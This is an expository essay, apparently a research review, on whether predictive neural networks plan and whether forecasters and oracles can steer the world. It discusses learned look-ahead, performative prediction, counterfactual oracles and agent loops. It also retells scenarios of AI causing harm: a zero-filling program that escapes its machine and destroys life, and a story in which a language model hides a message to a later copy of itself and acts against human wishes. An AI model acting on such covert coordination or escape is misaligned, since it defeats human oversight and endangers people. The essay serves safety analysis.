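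This network learned from outcomes, and its plans can run to the end of the level. It extends paths, abandons blocked ones and tries others, and it would be hard to describe this process as stored answers. Nobody gave the network a model of the game's rules, but it learned part of one, as we would expect from the theorems about world models. Bush and his co-authors also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game. They left open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

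### Two moves ahead in one pass

The chess network in Leela Chess Zero is closer to a system that only maps inputs to outputs than the Sokoban network, which keeps state between moves. The full engine combines this network with a separate search program, but researchers can also run the network alone. It then takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move in a single pass.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of Leela with 109 million parameters, which they adjusted to see only the current position. An earlier Leela had played games using search, and the new network learned to predict what that search produced. Its training therefore rewarded it for predicting a planner's output.

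The researchers picked 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should hold information about h4 before it answers, even though the rook doesn't move there until White's next turn.

To test this, they made a small change to a puzzle, such as removing a piece, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its activity for one square into a run on the original. In a middle layer, copying the square where the third move would land typically lowered the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands. On average, this effect was less than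 a third as large on their scale.

One small component of the network carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or below. A simple probe also read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random settings.

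These results show that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not that it compares several lines, which is what people usually mean by search. The researchers said they hadn't tested for that. Cruz (2025) tested for it in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each leading to a different third move. Interfering with the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, which is what we would expect if it compared the two lines. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint and seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

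Cruz still could not say whether this was "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching". The components he studied respond to particular arrangements of squares, such as an opponent capturing on the square where a piece has just landed, and they respond similarly whether the arrangement comes early or late in the sequence. A network could learn many such patterns and chain them together. It would be less flexible than the Sokoban network, which can backtrack, but it would still choose a move because of where the move leads.

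We also can't predict what a network will do just from finding look-ahead in it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would have chosen if its calculation had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first partway through, but the final layers replaced it with a worse one. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally.

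The lost solutions were mostly aggressive. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its final layers had learned a general preference for safe play, so they altered its internal activity to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They also ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move, so the fault lay in the network rather than in the training targets. An inspector therefore can't assume that a planner found inside a network controls its output, or that a network that plays badly on a test failed to work out a better move.

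### Learning an engine's scores

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through possible moves, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of about 24 years of computing on a single machine. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish by predicting each score from the position and the move.

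The network itself never picks a move. A short outer program asks it for the score of every legal move and plays the highest:

$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat{Q}(s, a)$$

Here *s* is the position, *a* is a legal move and *Q̂* is the predicted chance of winning. The network is a pure function that learned only to predict, but adding this line produces a program that chooses moves. By the test a commenter proposed under Byrnes's post, the complete program is a small agent, with the move as its free parameter and the predicted chance of winning as its criterion.

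The network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish used to train it. It can't have memorised most of the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

Ruling out memorisation doesn't establish that the network searches. It could have learned to look ahead within its layers, as Leela does, or to recognise features of a position that tend to go with high scores. Ruoss and colleagues did not examine its internals, but they did compare smaller networks of equal size and different depths. The network with four layers solved 40.5% of the puzzles, the one with eight solved 79.5%, and the one with 16 solved 81.3%. More layers would help a network search, since a search needs several steps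 in sequence, but they would also help it recognise complicated patterns.

The player sometimes fails to finish off a won game, and may switch between different ways of winning until it has lost its advantage. This isn't decisive evidence either, because the researchers recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network had no reason to learn which one was quickest.

Hubinger and his co-authors had suggested that a network that learned to play chess well by itself would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search. Leela provides some evidence for this. The imitation network doesn't settle the question, because Stockfish may have done all the searching before the network was trained. The network is similar in this way to the table copied from the steering version of the route finder, but it also gives good answers for inputs whose answers nobody had computed.

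### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models are the systems people most often describe as merely predicting. They produce text one fragment at a time, but training doesn't limit them to considering only the next fragment. The calculation for each later word can use the network's earlier internal activity, and training adjusts that earlier activity whenever doing so improves the later predictions. A model can therefore benefit from preparing for a word well before writing it.

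A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of planning, because the first line limits how the second can end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found internal features that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit".

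*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme in advance, from backward planning, in which it also chooses the words in between so that they lead to the rhyme. For example, someone who wants to end a line on "rabbit" has to write a line in which a rabbit makes sense. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

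*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports less planning in small models, based on experiments with the Qwen-3 family. Altering the features for a rhyme changed how the couplet ended in the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then kept the middle of each altered line, removed the alteration, and let the model finish. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The words in between had evidently done little to prepare for the new rhyme, so the researchers concluded that these models plan forward but not backward. They noted that the 60% is somewhat inflated because they used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully before the alteration.

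*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the rhyme from a model's activity at different points in the text. In larger models, the probes did better at the line break, where a writer might pause to plan, than at the first word of the new line. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear advantage.

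*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) goes beyond probes and reports a failed attempt to repeat Anthropic's intervention on small open models. Across 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 lines, no alteration at the line break changed the rhyme. The same alterations did change it when the researchers made them just before the model wrote the rhyming word. They concluded that these models choose the rhyme only when they reach it, and that planning may begin at some size between 2.6 billion parameters and the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also allowed that small models might plan in a form that their tools can't detect.

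The small models' results seem to conflict with the report of planning at 1 billion parameters, though different measures may explain part of the conflict. There is better evidence that larger models represent a rhyme early, because interventions support it in two model families, but this evidence covers only about one line of verse. Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" available together, which suggests that it represented alternatives, but doesn't show that it predicted where each would lead and compared them. Learned associations between rhyming words could be enough to make both available.

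A language model that represents a rhyme before reaching the end of the line may be predicting a human writer's plan rather than making its own. People who write couplets choose rhymes in advance, so a good predictor of couplets should anticipate them, as a listener may guess the end of a line in a song. Predicting and planning are harder to tell apart when the model writes the text, because its prediction of the ending then helps produce that ending.

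### What the planners plan about

The Sokoban results show that a network can develop a planner without anyone building one into it. The Leela results weaken one defence of Scientist AI, which assumes that a hidden agenda would not improve a network's predictions. Leela learned to predict a planner's choices, and looking ahead improved its predictions, so training would tend to reinforce looking ahead. Scientist AI's designers can still reply that this look-ahead serves only to improve prediction.

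Every network in these experiments plans only within its task. The Sokoban network receives an 8 × 8 grid and plans steps and pushes on it. Leela's look-ahead concerns squares on a chessboard. Neither network represents the computer it runs on or the people who might switch it off.

A learned planner can acquire a different goal from the one its designers intended. Hubinger and his co-authors imagine a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until they put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. But even if the network heads for the wrong object, its goal is still only about mazes.

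People disagree about how far this reassurance extends to language models. Some think that any aims a model picks up in training would concern only which words come next, unless something further happened to extend them. Others reply that we could just as well say a game-playing network's aims concern only which buttons to press. We describe its aims in terms of the game because it represents the game, and a language model represents much of the world its text describes. This reply shows that a language model could have goals about the world, since it has the material to form them, but not that any model does. Planning a rhyme is very weak evidence that one does.

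## Whether outputs can steer the world without a model of their effects

A system can affect the world without having goals about it or predicting what its outputs will do. A smoke alarm can empty a building without a model of people. For a forecaster, it matters whether having no model of its own effects also keeps it from repeatedly pushing events in one direction.

Suppose a service announces the chance of a run on a bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the announced chance is above 50%, many depositors panic, and the chance of a run is 95%. Otherwise, it is 10%. An announcement of 30% is therefore too high, and an announcement of 60% is too low. The only accurate announcements are 10% and 95%, and each is accurate because of how depositors respond to it.

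Forecasters often measure accuracy by log loss, which is low when they gave a high probability to what happened. If the service announces the true probability *p*, its expected loss is

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The expected loss is about 0.33 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.20 when *p* is 0.95. Both forecasts are honest, but anything that selects forecasts for accuracy will favour the one that causes the run. Such selection favours outcomes that are easier to predict, whether or not they are harmful. If panic led to a run only 60% of the time, the expected loss after an alarming forecast would be at least 0.67, and selection would favour the calm forecast.

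### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, and the higher payments then make default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes performativity as occurring whenever a prediction concerns people. That seems too broad, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. The review also notes that influence is sometimes the purpose, as when a doctor predicts an illness to prevent it.

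In the theory, θ stands for a model's parameters, *D*(θ) for the data that the world produces once people use the model, and ℓ for the loss on one case *Z*. Perdomo and his colleagues define two kinds of solution:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

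A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would not change it. An optimal model has the lowest loss when every model is scored on the data that its own use would produce. In the bank example, 0.1 and 0.95 are both stable, but only 0.95 is optimal.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the data that result from deploying a network as depending on its prediction function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs. The definition has no term for the network's internal knowledge, so a pure function can change the world it predicts even if it has no model of its effects.

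Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the actual chance of heads by 0.2 points. The table compares three forecasts by their expected squared error.

| Forecaster | Forecast of heads | True chance after the forecast | Expected squared error |
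|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data, when forecasts had no effect | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The forecaster with the lowest error exaggerates, because announcing 83% makes the coin a little more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. So when forecasts affect outcomes, rewarding accuracy does not always reward honesty.

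Ordinary retraining does not lead to this exaggeration. A developer who starts at 70% and repeatedly refits the forecast to the latest results will announce 74%, then 74.8%, and approach 75%. Perdomo and his colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is suitably curved and the data respond smoothly and weakly enough to the model. They also show that the stable and optimal points are close together under similar conditions.

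The bank example breaks these conditions, because moving the announcement from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the chance of a run from 0.1 to 0.95. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable points can be far from optimal and develops algorithms that look for the optimum directly. Anyone who uses such an algorithm is choosing a predictor partly for its effects on the world, even if the predictor has no model of those effects.

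Retraining may also never produce stable predictions. Suppose the forecasting version of the route finder repeats yesterday's travel times. It shows 20 minutes for Road A and 25 for Road B, so everyone takes A, which then takes 30. The next day it shows 30 for A and 25 for B, so everyone takes B. If the crowd slows B to 35 minutes while the empty Road A returns to 20, everyone goes back to A the next day. The program keeps sending the whole town from one road to the other without steering traffic towards any result.

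### What selects the forecast

A forecast can steer the world towards one future because the system chose it for its effects, because training selected for forecasts with those effects, or because people kept the systems that produced such forecasts. Only the first case requires the system to have a model of its effects.

If the bank forecaster calculates the expected score of every possible announcement, it will choose 0.95. To do this it needs a model of how depositors will react, so it resembles the steering version of the route finder. A forecaster with the same model might instead report the probability it believes. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a question with two accurate answers, one giving outcome A an 80% chance and the other giving it 30%. A system that maximises its expected score would choose 80%, because its log loss would be 0.50 instead of 0.61. An honest system,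 which only reports its beliefs, would not favour either answer. Training might favour the honest system, because finding the best-scoring report takes extra calculation that doesn't improve the score while forecasts have no effect. But the honest system still needs some way to choose between accurate answers, and in the bank's case it might choose the one that predicts a run.

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts a forecast towards the result that occurred, without taking into account whether a different forecast would have produced a result that was easier to predict. If the bank forecaster starts at 0.3, runs occur 10% of the time and its forecast drifts down to 0.1. If it starts at 0.6, runs occur 95% of the time and its forecast drifts up to 0.95. A commenter on Byrnes's post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* made the same point,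 that gradient descent settles at the first self-consistent forecast it reaches, not the one with the lowest loss.

Selecting forecasters by trial and error gives a different result. Suppose developers release 100 forecasters, each of which always announces the same randomly chosen number, and keep the one that does best over many months. They will almost certainly keep one that announces about 0.95. None of the forecasters has to represent depositors, panic or its own existence, and the selection process doesn't represent them either, but it reliably finds the forecast that causes runs.

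Training on old records avoids this incentive. Byrnes calls such training "postdiction" in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). GPT-3, for example, learned to guess words that people had usually written years earlier, so no guess could change the right answer. Byrnes warned that training can teach a system to make self-fulfilling prophecies when the outcome is still open. He illustrated this with Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine.

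Byrnes also showed how people can bring the problem back. In his example, a system learns by guessing share prices while investors secretly watch its guesses. When it expects a price to rise, they buy the share, and the price rises. When it expects a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting on falling prices. The system's forecasts of a rise therefore come true more often than its forecasts of a fall, so it gradually stops predicting falls. The investors' one-sided response caused this shift, even though the system never chose to raise prices and its training only corrected its mistakes.

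One of Byrnes's remedies is to tell the system what the investors did, so that it could learn that a price rose because people had acted on its guess. The system forecasts worse when it doesn't know its own effects, and learning about them corrects its forecasts. Ortega and his colleagues described a similar delusion, in which a model treats its own words as evidence about the world.

People also decide which systems stay in use. Suppose a regulator hires two forecasting services for separate regions, and one has settled on a forecast of 0.1 and the other on 0.95. If the regulator renews the contract of the service with the lower log loss, it will keep the second, whose region had more than nine times as many runs. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* raised the more general worry that if some prediction projects happen to have biases that help them avoid being shut down, the projects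 that survive longest will tend to have those biases.

Byrnes replied that camera makers also copy the features they like into later models, and that nobody worries about it. His comparison is fair when engineers understand what they are copying. It is less reassuring for the regulator, who sees only an impressive record of accuracy and may not realise that the forecasts helped bring about the outcomes they predicted.

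### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove an oracle's reward for causing an outcome. It pessimistically assumes that the oracle is extremely intelligent, tries to maximise its reward, and would manipulate its readers if that increased its reward. The proposal therefore changes what the oracle can gain from its answers and does not assume that the oracle is a non-agent.

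Their "counterfactual oracle" occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone. An automated judge waits for the result and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. If *F* is the quantity to predict and *o* is the answer, one suitable reward is

$$R=-I\,(F-o)^2$$

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The best answer is then the expected value of *F* in cases where nobody reads the answer. Persuading a reader can't increase the reward, because the reward is zero whenever there is a reader.

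In the bank example, depositors who hear no forecast stay calm, so under the rule the oracle answers 0.1 and has no incentive to answer 0.95. But publishing its answer can still make a run more likely. Suppose another bank is in trouble and has a 60% chance of a run even if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle answers 0.6, the service publishes it, and depositors panic, which raises the chance to 95%.

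Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the loss of accuracy with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would otherwise earn 6 would earn 7.8 after a prediction of 6. With training, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

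A perfect counterfactual oracle predicts the usual profit, so a company whose prediction people read earns 30% more than predicted. The remaining average squared error over the 26 companies should be about 19. A prediction of 10.5 for the company that usually earns 6 would have been accurate when published, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle scored on published predictions could learn to give that figure, but the scoring would then reward it for influencing the company.

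The method also has practical drawbacks. If the service hides one answer in 100, the oracle can learn from only one question in 100. The judge must also be able to find the right answer when nobody has read the prediction. For example, to score a hidden forecast about a medical treatment, somebody still has to test the treatment.

If the first oracle's answer is hidden, the people running the service also can't safely put the question to a second oracle. The first oracle might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that people who still want to know the answer would be tempted to ask again, perhaps in different words. It also describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer stays hidden but that people will read the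 other's. The oracles could then converge on a forecast that comes true because of its effects, which the design was meant to prevent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This might stop it from writing a persuasive message, but even if the bank forecaster may say only "run" or "no run", saying "run" can still empty the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking such an oracle questions where merely giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

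### Why training may not make a system blind to consequences

Counterfactual scoring is one way to try to produce consequence-blindness, which *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) calls ideal for safety. A consequence-blind oracle would ignore both what its prediction causes and what it reveals about the answers similar oracles will give. But the post describes consequence-blindness as unlikely to arise by default and leaves open how to make training more likely to produce it.

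Different systems can behave identically in training. Suppose developers train three systems to forecast bank runs, using a century of records from before anyone published such forecasts. The first predicts what would happen if it stayed silent. The second takes account of what people will do after reading its forecast. The third chooses whichever announcement will get the best score. All three give the same answers on the old records, because no announcement affected those runs, and testing them on more records from that period would not tell them apart. Their answers might differ only after someone began publishing their forecasts.

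The writers thought training might well produce "myopia", meaning optimizing only for the accuracy of the present answer. A commenter thought myopia was obviously the default. One of the writers replied that it was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushed towards it and nobody could yet test for it. Myopia would stop the bank forecaster from causing a run to get easier questions next year, but not from causing a run that made this month's answer accurate.

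The post offers one reason for optimism. People usually won't help a forecast come true if they expect the result to be bad for them, so self-fulfilling forecasts may tend to describe futures that look good to their audience. Bank runs are an exception. Depositors may all prefer that the bank survives, but each is better off withdrawing early if the others are about to.

Even a consequence-blind forecaster may have to predict its own announcement from the outside, like Byrnes's oracle in Mexico, and this may leave it with the same two self-consistent answers to choose between. The post suggests using a simpler forecaster's announcement in the calculation instead. If the simpler forecaster always announced 0.2, depositors would stay calm, and the answer would be 0.1. This gives a single answer, but that answer could change depending on which simpler forecaster the developers pick.

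In 2026, Bengio and his co-authors tried to supply the missing method by proposing consequence-invariant training. Even if it works, people will still react to the forecaster's answers, so developers would still need the guardrail.

### The program that fills memory with zeros

The bank forecaster affects people through answers that they read. A thought experiment in the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* goes further. Byrnes had asked for an example of a catastrophe caused by a program that optimises something but does not search through real-world causes. A commenter answered with the "0-optimizer" mentioned earlier, which optimises only for setting memory bits to zero. It can read and write memory but has no information about anything else.

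In the story, the program first fills its own memory with zeros. Through trial and error, it finds a flaw in the operating system and begins to erase other programs' memory. It then happens to send network requests, some of which return zeros. Those requests overload other computers, so the program has launched an attack even though it has no model of other computers. It goes on to disable all electronic communication and finally produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth.

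Every stage of the story requires luck, but much less if the program keeps what works. Suppose there are five steps, and each succeeds once in a million tries. If the program doesn't keep its successes, it must get all five in a row, and the chance of that is one in 10^30. If it can repeat each success and build on it, it needs only about five million tries on average. The first case is what Byrnes calls non-optimisation, and the second is his Level-1 optimisation.

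That calculation makes the story seem too likely, because it assumes that random tries can complete every step. Suppose breaking into the operating system takes one exact sequence of 20 bytes, and a partly correct sequence earns no extra zeros. There are 256^20, or about 10^48, possible sequences, and a program that tried a billion every second would need more than 10^31 years to try them all. Real flaws can be much easier to trigger, but erasing memory at random would probably crash the computer or delete the program. The story also doesn't explain how network traffic would lead to deadly radiation.

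The earlier steps are more believable. The same commenter recalled a program that learned to win a contest by claiming so much memory that its competitors on the same machine could not run, even though it had no access to information about them. Claiming memory is a single common operation that brings an immediate reward, so trial and error can find it easily. A program like this might well do local damage, but a global disaster would require many more discoveries, each with its own immediate reward.

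In later posts, Byrnes argued that the answer depends on how the program learns. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he considered a predictor that might manipulate people into giving it files full of zeros because they are easy to predict. He argued that gradient descent wouldn't push it to do so if developers fixed the training data and their order in advance. Each adjustment improves the predictor's answer to a question it has already been given. If it happened to find a way to get easier files, later adjustments would be as likely to remove that behavior as to keep it.

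*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* extends the argument to hardware. Its example is row-hammering, in which a program reads parts of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring parts flip. Let *f*(θ) be the loss that the algorithm is meant to calculate and *F*(θ) the number that ends up in memory after any interference. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the adjustments for gradient descent, uses the algorithm's intended steps to calculate the slope of *f*. Gradient descent therefore does not systematically favour a trick that lowers only *F*. Trial and error compares values of *F*, so it would keep the trick and improve it.

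This answers the thought experiment for a predictor that learns by backpropagation from fixed data, but not for the zero-filling program itself, which tries things and keeps whatever yields more zeros. Byrnes later added a note to the 2019 post saying that he was less confident in this part, and referred readers to *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*.

In that post, Byrnes imagined asking a predictor to name a promising material for solar cells and then giving it articles about whatever it named. If articles on pyrite were confusing and articles on hematite were clear, it might name hematite because the text that followed would then seem more plausible. A commenter pointed out that this would be a reasoning mistake, since confusing articles are no evidence against pyrite. Byrnes agreed, but thought a system that relied on rules of thumb might still make it. The commenter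 replied that recent systems did not seem to behave this way, because they learn to predict each word from the words before it. Critics also warned that training could produce a learned planner even if it did not reward effects on the world.

The bank forecaster needs much less luck than the zero-filling program. It doesn't have to find a way out of its computer, because people publish its answers and act on them.

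## What changes when the function is called in a loop

A short program can connect the function to the world by calling it, storing or carrying out the output, and calling it again with the result. Depositors make the same kind of connection for a forecaster when they read a forecast and withdraw their money, but the program can do it thousands of times an hour. The function stays the same, but the complete system can remember, pursue a goal and recover from setbacks.

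### Handing the state back

Programmers give a pure function a memory by writing it in this form:

$$f(s_t, x_t) = (s_{t+1}, y_t)$$

The function takes the current state *s* and a new input *x*, and returns a new state and an output *y*. Outer code stores the new state and passes it to the next call.

Suppose a program displays the average time for Road B. Its state is the number of trips so far and their average, say 4 trips and 25 minutes. After a 30-minute trip, the function returns the state "5 trips, 26 minutes", and the program displays 26. If the next trip takes 20 minutes, the function returns "6 trips, 25 minutes". The function stores nothing and always gives the same answer for the same state and trip, but a driver who saw only the trips and the screen would say that the program remembers.

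Engineers can rewrite any deterministic program with a memory in this way. This is useful because the state then passes through the outer code, where people can read it, limit its size or delete it.

### From a predictor to an agent

Suppose a van has to reach the station before a train leaves, and a predictor estimates its chance of success for each possible first move. It returns 0.2 for Road A, 0.5 for Road B and 0.7 for the ring road. If outer code displays these numbers, the system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The outer code could instead follow these steps:

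1. Call the predictor once for each move open to the van.
2. Steer the van into the move with the highest number.
3. Add the van's new position and the latest traffic reports to the input.
4. Return to the first step, unless the van has arrived or the train has left.

The van sets off on the ring road, then an accident blocks the road. In the next round, the predictor returns 0.1 for staying on the ring road and 0.4 for turning off, so the van turns off. The predictor has only estimated each probability separately, but to an onlooker the van seems to be trying to reach the station and to have found a way around an obstacle.

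The outer code has to request the chance of success if it *sends* the van down a road, not the success rate of vans that happened to take it. The predictor must also treat the loop's earlier moves as the loop's own choices, or it will make the error that Ortega and colleagues called a delusion.

Each number depends on an assumption about the rest of the trip. If the predictor learned from human drivers, 0.7 is the chance that a van arrives on time when it takes the ring road and a person drives it from there. But in a loop, the outer code compares the options again at every junction. If the predictions are accurate, the van should do at least as well as the drivers in the records, and often better, even though the predictor learned only what those drivers achieved.

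### Which part is the agent

One answer is that only the whole system is an agent. Neither part qualifies alone under the test a commenter proposed on Byrnes's post. The outer code has the options and the criterion, but it needs the predictor's world model to distinguish a good road from a bad one. The predictor has no criterion. If an engineer changes "highest" to "lowest" in the second step, the van takes Road A and avoids the station as skilfully as it previously headed there. The predictor is identical in both systems, so it can't be the part that aims to catch the train.

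The other answer is that the predictor is the agent, because it does the thinking. Nearly everything that makes the system capable, and so potentially dangerous, comes from the predictor. The outer code is simple enough to write in a few minutes. If an engineer replaced the predictor with a random number generator, the van would drive around town at random.

Abel and colleagues would say that the answer depends on the frame of reference. The choice of frame still matters for inspection, because an inspector can find the goal in the outer code but not in the predictor, and can't tell from the outer code alone how resourcefully the system might pursue that goal.

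The thinking component would be an agent on either view if training had produced a planner inside the predictor with its own criterion for choosing moves. The planner could output 0.9 for whichever move best met that criterion, and the outer code would carry out that move.

### Text and files as memory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe text generation as one function that a program applies repeatedly to its own output. Let *f*(*x*) be the token, a word or fragment of a word, that the model adds to the text *x*, and let the dot join two pieces of text:

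$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x)\cdot f(f^k(x))$$

After *k* steps, the text contains the original prompt and *k* new tokens, and this text is the state. (Real systems also keep intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute them from the text.)

In a language-model agent, the outer code also gives the model a task and a set of commands, such as opening a file or running a program. When the model writes a command, the outer code runs it and adds the result to the text. The model can save notes in a file and read them back after the original text has grown too long to keep. The agent's state then includes the text, the files and anything else its commands have changed.

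The van's outer code held the goal and compared the moves, but a language-model agent's outer code usually just executes what the model writes. The goal is an instruction in the model's input, and any comparison of options happens inside the network or in reasoning the model writes out. This makes the case for calling the model itself the agent stronger than it was for the van's predictor.

### What a single pass cannot compute

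Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text in parallel. A longer text adds parallel work but no sequential steps, and some problems seem to require steps done in sequence.

Given a long list of swaps among five cups, one of which hides a ball, a person would follow the ball from swap to swap. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits with "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. If TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, then no transformer can follow the ball through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass.

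A model that can write as it goes avoids the problem. Suppose the ball starts under cup 2 and the swaps are 2 with 5, 1 with 3, and 5 with 4. The model writes "5, 5, 4", one position after each swap. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the latest swap, so a single pass can easily compute it.

The gain depends on how much the model writes. The table shows Merrill and Sabharwal's results for an input of *n* tokens.

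| Steps before answering | Steps if *n* is 1,000 | What the steps add |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic in *n* | about 10 | Little, and no known practical problem for which they help |
| Linear in *n* | about 1,000 | Simulating any machine with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Quadratic in *n* | about 1,000,000 | Finding whether a path of arrows connects two points in a graph |
| Any fixed power of *n* | depends on the power | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |

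*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof. The transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The network has nowhere to keep the tape, so each token it outputs records what the machine did at that step. To read the current symbol, the network adds up the machine's past movements to get its position, then finds what the machine wrote when it was last there. The output serves as the machine's memory, just as the returned state does in the form *f*(*s*, *x*).

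These theorems assume a slightly idealised transformer and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. But experiments support the same conclusion. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that writing out intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on several sequential tasks, including one much like the cups. Networks with few layers gained the most.

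Researchers have also measured what large models can do without writing anything down first. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 sets of test questions and found that models such as GPT-5.5 have a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that would take a person about three minutes. This time had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

A network can do some planning in a single pass, despite the limits on that pass. Leela's chess network looks several moves ahead before it outputs a move, and a short plan may need only a few steps in sequence. But because of those limits, someone who tests a model one pass at a time will underestimate what it can do in a loop.

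### A message from an earlier call

After reading part of Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation with Ngo, one LessWrong user wrote a short story about a pure function that gives itself a memory. In *search is all you need*, a future language model wakes in a white room with all the world's knowledge on its computers. A slip of paper has a request for the best response to the COVID-19 pandemic. The model can write up to 20 words, and then it ceases to exist.

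The model's library contains nothing about COVID-19, and the latest year it describes as past is 2019, so the model infers that it is probably 2020 or later. It writes a sensible answer about prevention and vaccines, but ends with "algorithms that" where it would normally have written "disease-specific vaccines". At the next call, the slip of paper contains this answer. The model sees that it would not have chosen the last two words, concludes that an earlier copy left them as a message, and ends the pandemic in a way people would not have wanted.

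The signal can be this small because both calls run the same network, so the second call can work out the same plan and needs to learn only that it isn't the first. But the story assumes that the network already has a goal about the world, that every call shares this goal, and that the network can tell real use from training. It also assumes that outer code will pass the text back to the network, and only this assumption follows from running the function in a loop.

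A reader objected that a model that has learned only to complete text doesn't want to survive or affect anything. Another replied that nobody knew enough to rule out such desires, and gave about a 5% chance that a distant successor, "GPT-29", would be a powerful agent that had them. The story's author admitted to cheating a little to resolve the plot quickly.

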